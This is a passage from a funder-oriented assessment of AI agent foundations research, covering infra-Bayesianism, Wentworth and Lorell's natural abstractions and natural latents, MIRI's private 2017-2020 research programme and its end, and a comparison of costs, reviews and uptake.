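Few people could follow the original posts. In January 2021 adamShimi, who wrote a guide to them, called the sequence "really dense" and hard to understand fully. In September 2022 Diffractor (Appel), Parker and Garrod published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* because, they acknowledged, people found the work formidable. In 2023 someone offered a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* rather than the 2020 sequence, whose notation is obsolete.

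The formal papers also helped, because they use the standard vocabulary of learning theory. Appel and Kosoy's conference paper was titled "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" on the forum, but its official title leaves out "infra-Bayesian".

Another worry is that an agent that expects the worst will be far too cautious. Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward such an agent loses through caution, using what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. They were a team of 14 and a mentor in SPAR, an AI safety mentorship programme, and presented the work at a workshop of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. In one experiment, the arm that usually gave the higher reward might also carry a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether this trap existed.

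When 99 per cent of worlds had the trap, a Bayesian agent that started out 99 per cent sure there was none suffered the catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian. That starting belief was about as wrong as possible, and a Bayesian with the correct probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1 per cent of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct probability. The experiment therefore supports infra-Bayesianism only where a designer has no good way to choose a probability.

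Appel and Kosoy partly answer the charge of pessimism. If several hypotheses on the learner's list are true, an agent with low regret on all of them will do at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. In the earlier example, it would earn at least about 0.6 a round if "between 0.6 and 0.9" were on the list and true. But someone has to put that hypothesis on the list. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, since at least one hypothesis must still be true, and if the only true one is very vague, the guarantee is very weak.

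For a funder concerned about AI risk, the most serious objection is that today's AI systems are trained neural networks that nobody designed as infra-Bayesian agents. Aryal and colleagues' agents chose between two options in toy problems. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that experiments alone cannot tell us how a system will behave at a larger scale or in a new setting, but theory and experiment together might. She also compares the theory to thermodynamics, because an engineer who understands heat and entropy reasons better about engines even without calculating anything.

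The comparison would be more persuasive if the theory had already helped someone understand an existing AI system. Kosoy also argues more generally that any fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. She thinks an AI system that lacks some aspect of agency we don't understand will probably be too weak to protect humanity, and one that has it will probably be misaligned. Even if this is right, it applies equally to every open question about agency, so it gives a funder no reason to choose this programme over another.

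### What a funder could have known in 2022

The lack of formal papers in 2022 was only weak evidence against the programme, because the two people doing most of the work were putting their proofs in forum posts. Kosoy had written three papers by March 2021, according to Filan (2021), so there was little reason to doubt she could write more. Formal papers in theoretical fields are also often slow to appear. But the posts were only weak evidence in the programme's favour, because few people had the time and training to check them.

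The direction of the work was more worrying. In August 2020, Kosoy and Appel had named bandits and game theory among the subjects of later posts. Nearly two years later, the most visible new result was physicalism, which tackled a much more ambitious problem, and the bandit results had not appeared. A sceptic could reasonably have suspected that the theory was growing where it was hardest to test.

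A funder could have paid a mathematician to check the central theorems over a few months, and asked Kosoy and Appel for the bandit results. Any specialist in learning theory could have judged whether a regret bound was correct and new without having a view on AI risk. The request would not have forced Kosoy and Appel to change their plans, because they had chosen the subject themselves.

The length of the grant would have mattered a good deal. Kosoy's thesis is dated 10 May 2024, so a two-year grant that began in August 2022 would have covered it, while one that began in April 2022 would have ended a few weeks too early. A draft would have existed by the end of either grant, so a funder who asked for drafts would have been less likely to stop funding the programme just before the thesis was finished.

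It would have been harder to judge whether anyone else would use the theory. Kosoy thought there were many problems that new people could work on in parallel. An advertisement for a mathematician to join the work appeared in April 2022, and by the following April an organisation called ALTER had announced a prize to encourage others. The online mathematics encyclopedia nLab has a short entry on the theory, *infra-Bayesianism*. The most substantial outside use came in 2026 from the SPAR team, which Kairos and SPAR fully funded. Pathak now works with Kosoy at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, so their joint paper shows that the programme can recruit, but it does not count as independent use of the theory.

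In 2023, Kosoy judged that progress had been good for the hours invested, but that most of the work was still to come and might not be finished in time. The later papers support the first part. A funder who had kept paying for the mathematics would have got new theorems, one set of them at a leading conference on learning theory, but no evidence yet that they make any AI system safer.

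## Natural abstractions: a hypothesis with theorems and few tests

An infra-Bayesian agent has to be given its list of hypotheses. John Wentworth studies the earlier question of how a learner comes to divide the world into things like trees, temperatures and people. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds learning about the same world will divide it in much the same way. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts translate into another's. They have published much less evidence that real minds or machines have such concepts.

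### Why shared concepts would help

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 project announcement, divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description. For example, to predict how a gas will push on a piston, you need its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

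Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The world might compress well in several different ways, so two minds could both have compact concepts but different ones. Or machines might agree with one another on concepts that no person uses.

If all three are true, engineers could expect an AI system to have something close to the human concept of a person or an injury. They could look for that concept inside the system and try to define the system's goals in terms of it. In the most hopeful version, described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger thought Wentworth had made the case for a non-negligible chance that trained models would share our concepts closely enough to be aligned "by default". But a system can understand injury without having the goal of preventing it, so shared concepts would solve only part of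 the problem.

### Two conditions on a concept

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. A doctor's model of a patient might include an infection, which explains both the fever and the cough. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural over the parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once you know the latent, the parts carry no further information about one another;
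- redundancy: you can still work out the latent when any one part is missing.

Suppose you roll a die with an unknown bias 100 times. Before you know the bias, a lot of sixes in the first 99 rolls should make you think a six more likely on the last. Once you know it, the earlier rolls don't help you predict the last, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately. If 25 of the 100 rolls are sixes, you will put the chance of a six at 25 per cent, give or take about 4 percentage points. Hiding one roll changes the estimate to 24.2 or 25.3 per cent, a small change compared with that uncertainty.

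The exact tally of the rolls fails both conditions, even though it looks like an equally good summary. Anyone who knows the tally and 99 of the rolls can deduce the hundredth, so the rolls are not independent given the tally. And 99 rolls are not enough to determine the full tally. According to the discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math*, a 2023 post by Wentworth and Lorell, a good latent needs a little noise, which removes the fine detail that would reveal the missing roll.

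*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter form of redundancy, in which each part alone determines the latent. One roll reveals very little about a die, so the paper groups the rolls into two large batches and treats each batch as a part. Grouping also keeps the error bound lower, because the bound grows with the number of parts.

Our 100 rolls are too few for this. Each batch of 50 would estimate the bias with a margin of about 6 points, so one batch could easily suggest 20 per cent and the other 30. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses two batches of 1,000 rolls, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points, and claims only that either batch reveals the bias "to reasonable precision". However large the batches are, adding the second narrows the margin by about 30 per cent, so one batch never contains everything that the two reveal together. Rounding the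 bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but if the rounding is coarse, the first batch still carries information about where the bias lies within the rounded interval, which spoils mediation.

The conditions suit concepts that mark off distinct kinds of thing better than concepts that measure an amount very finely. For example, if the die is either fair or loaded to roll a six half the time, fifty rolls are enough to identify which kind it is more than 99 times in 100. Once you know the kind, the two batches are independent.

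### When one mind's concept is contained in another's

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories can make all the same predictions yet have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell address a version of it in which Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could calculate hers.

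Alice can be sure that Bob's latent contains hers if hers is natural and his satisfies mediation. Mediation means that the two parts are connected only through Bob's latent, so it must contain any information they share. Alice's latent is shared information because she can read it off either part. Bob's latent may also contain more, as when hers is the kind of die and his is the kind of die together with the name of the factory that made it.

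Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose either part as his latent, since each trivially accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever part he picks, so she must be able to recover it from either part alone, which is the strict redundancy condition. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each can be calculated from the other, and they differ only in their labels.

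The theorem also covers latents that meet the conditions approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once you know Bob's is at most

mediation error of Bob's latent + uncertainty about Alice's latent given part 1 + uncertainty about Alice's latent given part 2.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She considers every bias equally likely beforehand. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch determines its own majority side with no error, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority side. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 3 percentage points of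 50%, because either side could be the majority in a given batch. The paper's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12 bits, but adding the mediation error and the two redundancy errors separately gives 0.058.

This clearly illustrates how the errors add up, but it isn't an example of a natural latent, because the bias is the mediating variable, the majority side is the redundant one, and neither meets both conditions well. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die as natural latents only informally, without calculating an error for either.

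### What the guarantee leaves out

Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about the two parts, though they may disagree about everything else. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but one of the paper's authors acknowledged in discussion that it has no such tolerance for small disagreements in prediction. This is a serious gap for the intended use, since a person and an AI system that learned from different data will hardly ever make identical predictions about anything.

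They also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts separated in space or time. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* showed why the choice matters by imagining three doughnuts, each from a different box, and asking whether they have a natural latent. All the boxes have the same mix of sizes, but only two have the same mix of flavours. Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour and looking for a latent among the sizes alone, but he conceded that with this much freedom, one can find some shared variable in almost any collection. A good method should find the concept "tree" in a thousand trees but find nothing in a heap of car tyres, wallpapers and hydrogen atoms.

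One philosophical objection to the hypothesis is that deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles requires choosing a scale at which to ignore detail, and different observers could choose different scales. Even temperature may then depend on the observer's choice.

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts become independent once you fix some quantity that can be determined with certainty from either part alone. Two single flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, even approximately, because one flip is poor evidence of the bias. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* called it an open question which environments and agents produce many natural latents. The hypothesis depends on the answer, because theorems about natural latents are of little use if natural latents are rare.

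The theorem also does not show that minds will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity should favour it. It is also the largest summary that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must cope with missing inputs should keep track of it. Both points are plausible, but neither proves that any particular learner will form natural latents.

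Finally, we can know that Bob's latent contains Alice's without knowing where to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. An engineer looking for the concept of injury among billions of numerical settings has the same problem.

### The 2023 critique

Before *Natural Latents: The Math*, the theory was spread over several years of forum posts and much of it was informal. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan summarised the programme, wrote out proofs of several of its results, and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

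The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The separate "redundant information hypothesis" is Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. Evidence that different systems learn similar abstractions would support the natural abstraction hypothesis even if his description is wrong.

Chan formally proved what Wentworth calls the Telephone theorem, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. When information about a source passes from layer to layer of a system, no layer can have more of it than the layer before, so the amount must eventually level off. The only information that survives is in quantities that each layer passes on perfectly. These quantities have the same value in neighbouring layers, which Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint.

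Lang proved a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Roughly, if a fixed number of summary figures captures everything a sample can reveal about an unknown quantity, however large the sample grows, the data must come from a special family of distributions. Wentworth wanted to show that natural abstractions have this mathematical form.

Jenner and colleagues objected that several key claims had no theorem behind them. One faulty step was Wentworth's assumption that deterministic constraints practically guarantee a small summary. If a line of people each photocopy a book and pass it on, the entire text survives perfectly, so the summary is as long as the book. This was a gap in the central argument, because the hypothesis includes the claim that summaries are small. Wentworth basically agreed. He said he had relied on intuitions from physics,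 that the step was arguably false in general, and that he had been overexcited when he made one of the claims.

They also doubted that Wentworth's theory was a good way to find out whether minds converge on the same abstractions, though they wanted to know the answer. They thought it a worrying sign that almost two years had passed since he announced the testing project, and more than three since the work began. Wentworth thought that a researcher who doesn't yet know the right formalism should sketch at whatever level he does know. That is reasonable advice in a preparadigmatic field, but the faulty step concerned a precise property, and Wentworth could have found the photocopy example himself by checking simple cases.

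Another reviewer that year thought Wentworth had good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found his technical ideas underwhelming on close inspection.

### What later work repaired

The natural latent framework fixed much of this. Its conditions apply to two parts at any distance, whereas the Telephone theorem describes what information survives far along a chain. Small violations of mediation or redundancy now lead to only small errors in the conclusion, a guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell had regarded as a major missing piece. The 2025 paper also drops the claim that summaries must be small. For example, a book's entire text is a natural latent for two copies of the book.

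This makes the theory easier to defend but less ambitious. A proof that most of the physical world has compact natural latents would support the original hypothesis directly, but the 2025 paper doesn't attempt one.

Wentworth and Lorell also worked on how to find natural latents in practice. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method whose result is guaranteed to be worse than the best possible one by at most a bounded amount. If the method finds nothing good, then nothing much better exists. Experimenters need this guarantee because without it, a failed search might only mean that the search was poor.

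Other repairs are unfinished. One proof was meant to connect natural latents that involve some randomness with ones that the observations fully determine, but it relied on faulty earlier work. Wentworth and Lorell proposed a conjecture that might repair it. Lorell then found by numerical search that the most general version was false, though the narrower version they needed still looked right to them.

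At least one reader has checked the central theorem independently. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof, which its author worked out as an exercise. There is less evidence that others find the theory useful. One reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* sometimes uses the idea to decide whether an anecdote is relevant to a broad question, but said he hadn't got much value from it so far. He also suspected that he could have learned the same lessons from older methods.

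Other researchers are working on related theories. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work full-time in this area. Alongside the 2025 paper, it lists the factored space models of Garrabrant and his colleagues and Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*. Demski has written a post about condensation, and Resolution's team also plans to work on concepts. Several people in agent foundations evidently think the question is a good one, which is some support for Wentworth's choice of problem but doesn't show that his answer is correct.

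### Similar networks and direct tests

Wentworth and Lorell cite several kinds of evidence for convergence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers find interpretable structure inside neural networks. Engineers can merge separately trained networks or graft part of one onto another, which would be surprising if each represented information in its own way. And *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and three co-authors, argues that different networks largely converge on common internal representations.

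These findings fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, but nobody derived them from the mathematics of natural latents. Most large networks learn from text and photographs produced by people, and their designers use similar architectures and training methods. That might make two networks resemble each other even if the world could be divided up in many equally good ways. The findings should raise a funder's confidence that current AI systems share many concepts with us. But they provide almost no evidence that Wentworth and Lorell have described those concepts correctly, because a rival theory of convergence would predict the findings just as well.

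It is also unclear what would count against the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, by a participant in an agent foundations fellowship, argues against it. In the discussion that followed, a defender rejected examples of systems with different abstractions as counterevidence, describing the hypothesis as a claim about what one can prove about environments. Someone then reasonably asked what strong evidence against it would look like. If the hypothesis is only about environments, a funder can't count networks with similar abstractions as evidence for it while ignoring networks with different ones.

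A direct test could use the two conditions to design an artificial world in which the experimenter knows which patterns are natural latents. She would then train several very different networks on data from that world. The presence of a natural latent in all of them would prove little, since by the theorem any complete explanation of the data contains it. She would have to check whether the networks represent the natural latents in a form simple enough to find, and whether they differ more on the other patterns. Small networks would be enough for a first attempt.

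The 2025 paper reports no experiment of this kind on networks or people. Wentworth set aside six months in 2021 to focus on testing the hypothesis, but his retrospective on them, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, is more about his research process and reasoning than about results.

### Who paid, and on what evidence

The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety and other work on the long-term future, gave Wentworth $35,000 in 2021 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one did not score it.

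Hubinger, who wrote the fund's explanation, found the subject very exciting but didn't expect the analysis to change his mind much about whether alignment would happen by default. He would have supported Wentworth even if the project hadn't excited him. He thought researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they could follow their own judgment. He added that he, Garrabrant and Demski all thought highly of Wentworth's work, and he considered MIRI researchers good judges of agent foundations.

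They were probably good judges of whether Wentworth was one of the better people in the field, but all three had chosen to work at MIRI, so they were less well placed to judge whether the field was worth funding. When Open Philanthropy faced the same difficulty in 2016, it commissioned reviews from professors with no stake in the answer. Such reviews would have been excessive for a $35,000 grant, but they are easier to justify for larger ones.

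By 2025 the amounts were larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell. These totals included advance grants already awarded, $200,000 for Wentworth's research and $130,000 for Lorell's. The money was to come from Jaan Tallinn, for whom the fund evaluates applications. Soares was one of the twelve people who evaluated applications in that round. The announcement lists the amounts each group of evaluators recommended and gives the purpose as general support, but it does not assess the research.

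The 2025 paper acknowledges both funds. The two sets of awards total $523,000 if Tallinn completed all the recommended grants. The true total may well be higher, because some grants never appear in public reports. In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed that 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, had asked to be left out of its public reports.

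A funder could learn quite a lot from forum posts in this case. The posts let outsiders read the work before it was finished, and Jenner and colleagues wrote something close to a referee's report, with proofs, at no cost to the funders. But nobody was obliged to write it. Without the review, the faulty step about small summaries might have stood for years, and a funder who saw only posts and enthusiastic comments would have had no way to notice.

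Because so few people work on the hypothesis, a grant to test it can also be a bet on one researcher. A year without experiments is no reason to stop for a funder who gave Wentworth tenure as a bet on his judgment, but it should disappoint a funder who is paying for a test. The 2021 grant was officially for tools to test the hypothesis, but Hubinger mainly defended it as a bet on Wentworth, which made it hard to say afterwards whether it had succeeded. A later funder could support Wentworth and Lorell's work as theory and pay someone else to run the experiment.

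## MIRI's unpublished research programme, 2017 to 2020

Jenner and colleagues could find the faulty step in Wentworth's argument because he had posted it. Outsiders could not check most of the research that MIRI's leaders were most excited about between 2017 and 2020, because MIRI kept it private. MIRI spent more each year and then announced that the research had largely failed.

### What MIRI was trying to build

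MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting new lines of research while continuing with agent foundations. The ideas for the new research came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a precursor to it around 2015.

Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in small steps to improve its answers. Nobody designs the resulting machinery, and it is hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different basis for powerful optimisation, one that people could understand and direct from the start. It also wanted to run computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called this "blue sky" research and expected most outsiders to see no practical use in it, but he wrote of himself and his colleagues that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

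The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. This changed whom MIRI could hire, because any excellent engineer might speed up the new work, while agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to add about ten research staff in two years. MIRI (2019) reported eight additions and a ninth due in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20.

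MIRI budgeted $2.1 million for 2017, then spent $3.75 million in 2018, about $6 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. These figures add up to about $19.5 million, but they cover everything MIRI did, including agent foundations, recruitment workshops and a new office. MIRI's annual reviews give no separate figure for the new programme, so the total is only an upper limit on its cost.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

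In November 2018, MIRI announced that its results would stay private unless it explicitly decided to release them. The policy covered most of its research, including much of agent foundations.

One of Soares's reasons for not publishing was that a better understanding of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He thought MIRI should publish its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, making the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning, even though an engineer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have.

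Soares also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. Several had noticed that they avoided ideas they would have to check for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Finally, writing for outsiders takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists lost little by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into equations.

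The argument from danger is the strongest of these, and an outsider who hasn't seen the research can't dismiss it. Almost any group doing early theoretical work could make the other two, including one with nothing worth publishing. Soares acknowledged that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. It would make recruiting harder, reduce criticism from researchers elsewhere, and leave donors less able to tell whether the work deserved support. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because money had become less of a constraint.

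### What donors had to go on

Four days after announcing the policy, MIRI asked the public for donations. MIRI (2018) described some of its published agent foundations results as "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. One, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, appeared in 2019. The other was by Soares, who had solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda about how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He found the solution while working mainly on the new directions, so it was a rare concrete sign that they were productive. He promised a paper "soon", then added "Or, at least, eventually". MIRI still listed it as forthcoming in May 2019.

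MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) also gave donors Garrabrant's predictions of how much progress MIRI's agent foundations research would make in 2018, along with his later scores for the published part. Both use a scale where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
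| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Secrecy made these scored forecasts hard to use, although they are the kind of evidence a funder would want. More of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. A low score for world-models could mean that MIRI had made little progress or that it had not published the progress it made. MIRI made no public predictions for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

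Donors had little information about the new programme beyond its leaders' impressions. In May 2019, MIRI described progress during 2018 as steady and significant, though much slower than it would have liked. That December, Soares again reported progress that was steady but slower than expected. He said he felt a little less confused every week. He might notice, for instance, that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have no exciting results yet, but expected some "reasonably soon" and said that sizeable results in this kind of research are often years apart.

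That may well be true, but a group that was getting nowhere could say it too. Such reports are also hard to compare between organisations, because some organisations write more cheerfully than others. A change in one organisation's reports is more informative. In MIRI's, Soares went from high excitement to open disappointment in about a year, which gave readers some warning of what followed.

Some donors held back. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), the 2019 campaign raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the secrecy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI also blamed low cryptocurrency prices, changes to American tax law and fewer offers to match donations, but did not know how much each factor had mattered. But Open Philanthropy,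 its largest funder, raised its support to its highest level in 2020.

MIRI could have let a reviewer whom donors trusted read the private work and report only whether it was any good, rather than publishing everything or asking for trust. In 2016, it had shown Open Philanthropy the logical induction result in confidence, and Soares's policy allowed sharing findings with chosen groups. Some researchers might have disliked having even one outside reader, but the risk of leaking something dangerous would have been small.

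### How the programme ended

In December 2020, MIRI published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before someone built dangerously capable AI. Soares and others still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

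MIRI did not describe what the team had built or where it had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from its mistakes and funders could not judge which of Soares's three explanations was right. The answer matters for assessing the secrecy because outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory, as they did with Wentworth's, but could have done much less about bad execution.

MIRI deserves credit for stopping. It told donors that the work had failed, and held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. It had already received about $6.4 million that year, and could have gone on promising results because few outsiders were in a position to notice the failure. Its openness is good evidence that MIRI's leaders would report bad news about their own research, which makes a long grant to them safer.

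After stopping the programme, MIRI still expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, while it looked for a new plan.

### Why this was not a test of agent foundations

The programme that Soares gave up on was separate from agent foundations. Statements that MIRI's research failed are easily misread as being about agent foundations, particularly because some people use that name for any basic research on agency. Garrabrant, Demski and others worked on agent foundations throughout, and *Embedded Agency* and Cartesian frames both date from these years. In the same post as Soares's statement, MIRI picked out Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of 2020. MIRI (2024) later wrote that it had supported both programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

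The two programmes had a lot in common. Soares described the new one as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles, and told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. He and Fallenstein had also written the 2014 agenda. A funder who backed agent foundations mainly because they trusted Soares and Fallenstein to pick promising problems should therefore trust that judgement somewhat less after 2020. But the new programme's failure has no bearing on whether the published theorems are correct, and little on whether they are useful. The new programme was an attempt to build a practical foundation for AI in software, which the agent foundations researchers had not tried to do.

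### The change of strategy in 2024

In its next strategy update, in 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, a change it had begun in 2023. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers anywhere would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI research looked a little less hopeless.

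In a note to the update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing that research was the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, some of it drawing on MIRI's experience in agent foundations.

One commenter disputed the pessimism itself in a long reply. He guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so he considered their failure poor evidence that the problem was too hard. He gave the example of physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, because they assumed that something must be absolutely at rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter also cited Newton and Darwin, and suggested that conceptual progress often looks to outsiders like one person doing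 something odd until a finished work makes sense of it. He wanted more people to try, starting from different assumptions.

He is right that a dozen or so similar attempts cannot show that a problem is insoluble. But his historical examples are all successes, as are the precedents Soares gave in answer to Dewey, so they only weakly support expecting a solution within ten years. Darwin's theory also seemed sudden only to his readers, since Darwin had worked on it for about twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*.

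Another objection is based on MIRI's own plan to pause AI development. When MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024, a commenter on its newsletter pointed out that the purpose of a pause is to use the extra time for something. If MIRI won its pause, the world would need the kind of slow research that MIRI had just stopped sponsoring. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI (2024) posted the same strategy update, a supporter drew the opposite lesson, that someone has to slow down AI if alignment research can't be sped up. The two views are compatible, since one person can campaign for a pause while another does the research.

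Research can be too slow and still yield results. Late in 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That criticism applies as much to research MIRI had no part in as to agent foundations. New theorems would be evidence against the view that the research yields nothing, but not necessarily against the view that it is too slow. Someone who thinks it is too slow should reconsider if AI development is paused or if advanced AI is forecast to arrive later.

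### Technical research at MIRI since then

In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". A year later, MIRI told donors that it continued to support a small amount in-house. It had spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Of that, it put $2.3 million under "research", a heading that also covered most of its governance work. MIRI's total spending, which fell after 2020, was back near its 2020 level, but much less of it paid for alignment research.

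Lack of money does not explain the small share. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser fell well short of its $6 million target, but large gifts afterwards, including $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, helped MIRI roughly triple its reserves. In 2026 MIRI still described the alignment problem on its website as not on track to be solved in time. The latest posts it listed there that autumn were about policy and communications, not technical alignment.

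## How the cases compare in cost, reception and use

A funder of agent foundations is most likely to hear about logical induction, embedded agency, infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions. In the table, "unknown" means the information is not in the public record.

| | Logical induction | Embedded agency | Infra-Bayesianism | Natural abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work | Late 2015 to 2016, after earlier attempts | 2018; successor theories 2020 to 2024 | 2020 to 2026, with a forerunner in 2017 | About 2020 to 2025 |
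| People | Five authors | Two authors; up to eight on the successor papers | Two main authors; about three full-time in 2025 | Two main authors; one to ten full-time in 2025 |
| Known funding | No separate figure; at most about $3 million | Unknown | Unknown | About $523,000 in announced awards |
| Form of publication | Long preprint, then a conference paper | Informal survey, then papers | Forum posts, then a thesis, a conference paper and preprints | Forum posts, then a paper |
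| Strongest theorem | A computable logical inductor exists | None in the survey; for factored sets, separate histories match statistical independence | Limits on regret when hypotheses leave things open | Any latent that satisfies mediation contains every natural latent |
| Outside review | Conference referees; one very positive expert review | Unknown | Thesis examiners; conference referees in 2025 | A long critique in 2023; refereeing unknown |
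| Uptake | A theory of bounded rationality with two outside co-authors; a passage in a survey for mathematicians | Terms shared with experiments on deceptive models; influence unproven | One mentorship team in 2026 | One reader's shorter proof; no known application |

Work on all four appeared online first. Logical induction reached an academic conference within a year. Infra-Bayesianism took five years, and the central work on natural abstractions may not have reached one yet.

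Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism have the best evidence of technical quality, because conference referees accepted papers on both. Natural abstractions received at least as much scrutiny from Jenner and colleagues, who found a faulty step.

The cases differ more in how far they advanced their own agendas. Logical induction answered much of a question MIRI posed in 2014. Infra-Bayesianism still needs a weak form of realizability, and the theorem on natural latents covers less than Wentworth's original hypothesis. *Embedded Agency* mostly restated an agenda, and factored sets later helped with a few of its problems.

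None of the four has a known use in an AI system that anyone relies on. If this research has reduced risk, it has probably done so by changing what other people study.

### What a paper cost

In *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation* (February 2016), Rob Wiblin proposed an anonymous survey of people who knew MIRI's work. He said he was satisfied with MIRI's cause and general competence, but was in a poor position to judge its research. One commenter suggested comparing MIRI with academic groups on publications per dollar or per researcher. He or she guessed that MIRI would do badly, but warned that a simple count might be unfair to people working in unusual branches of science.

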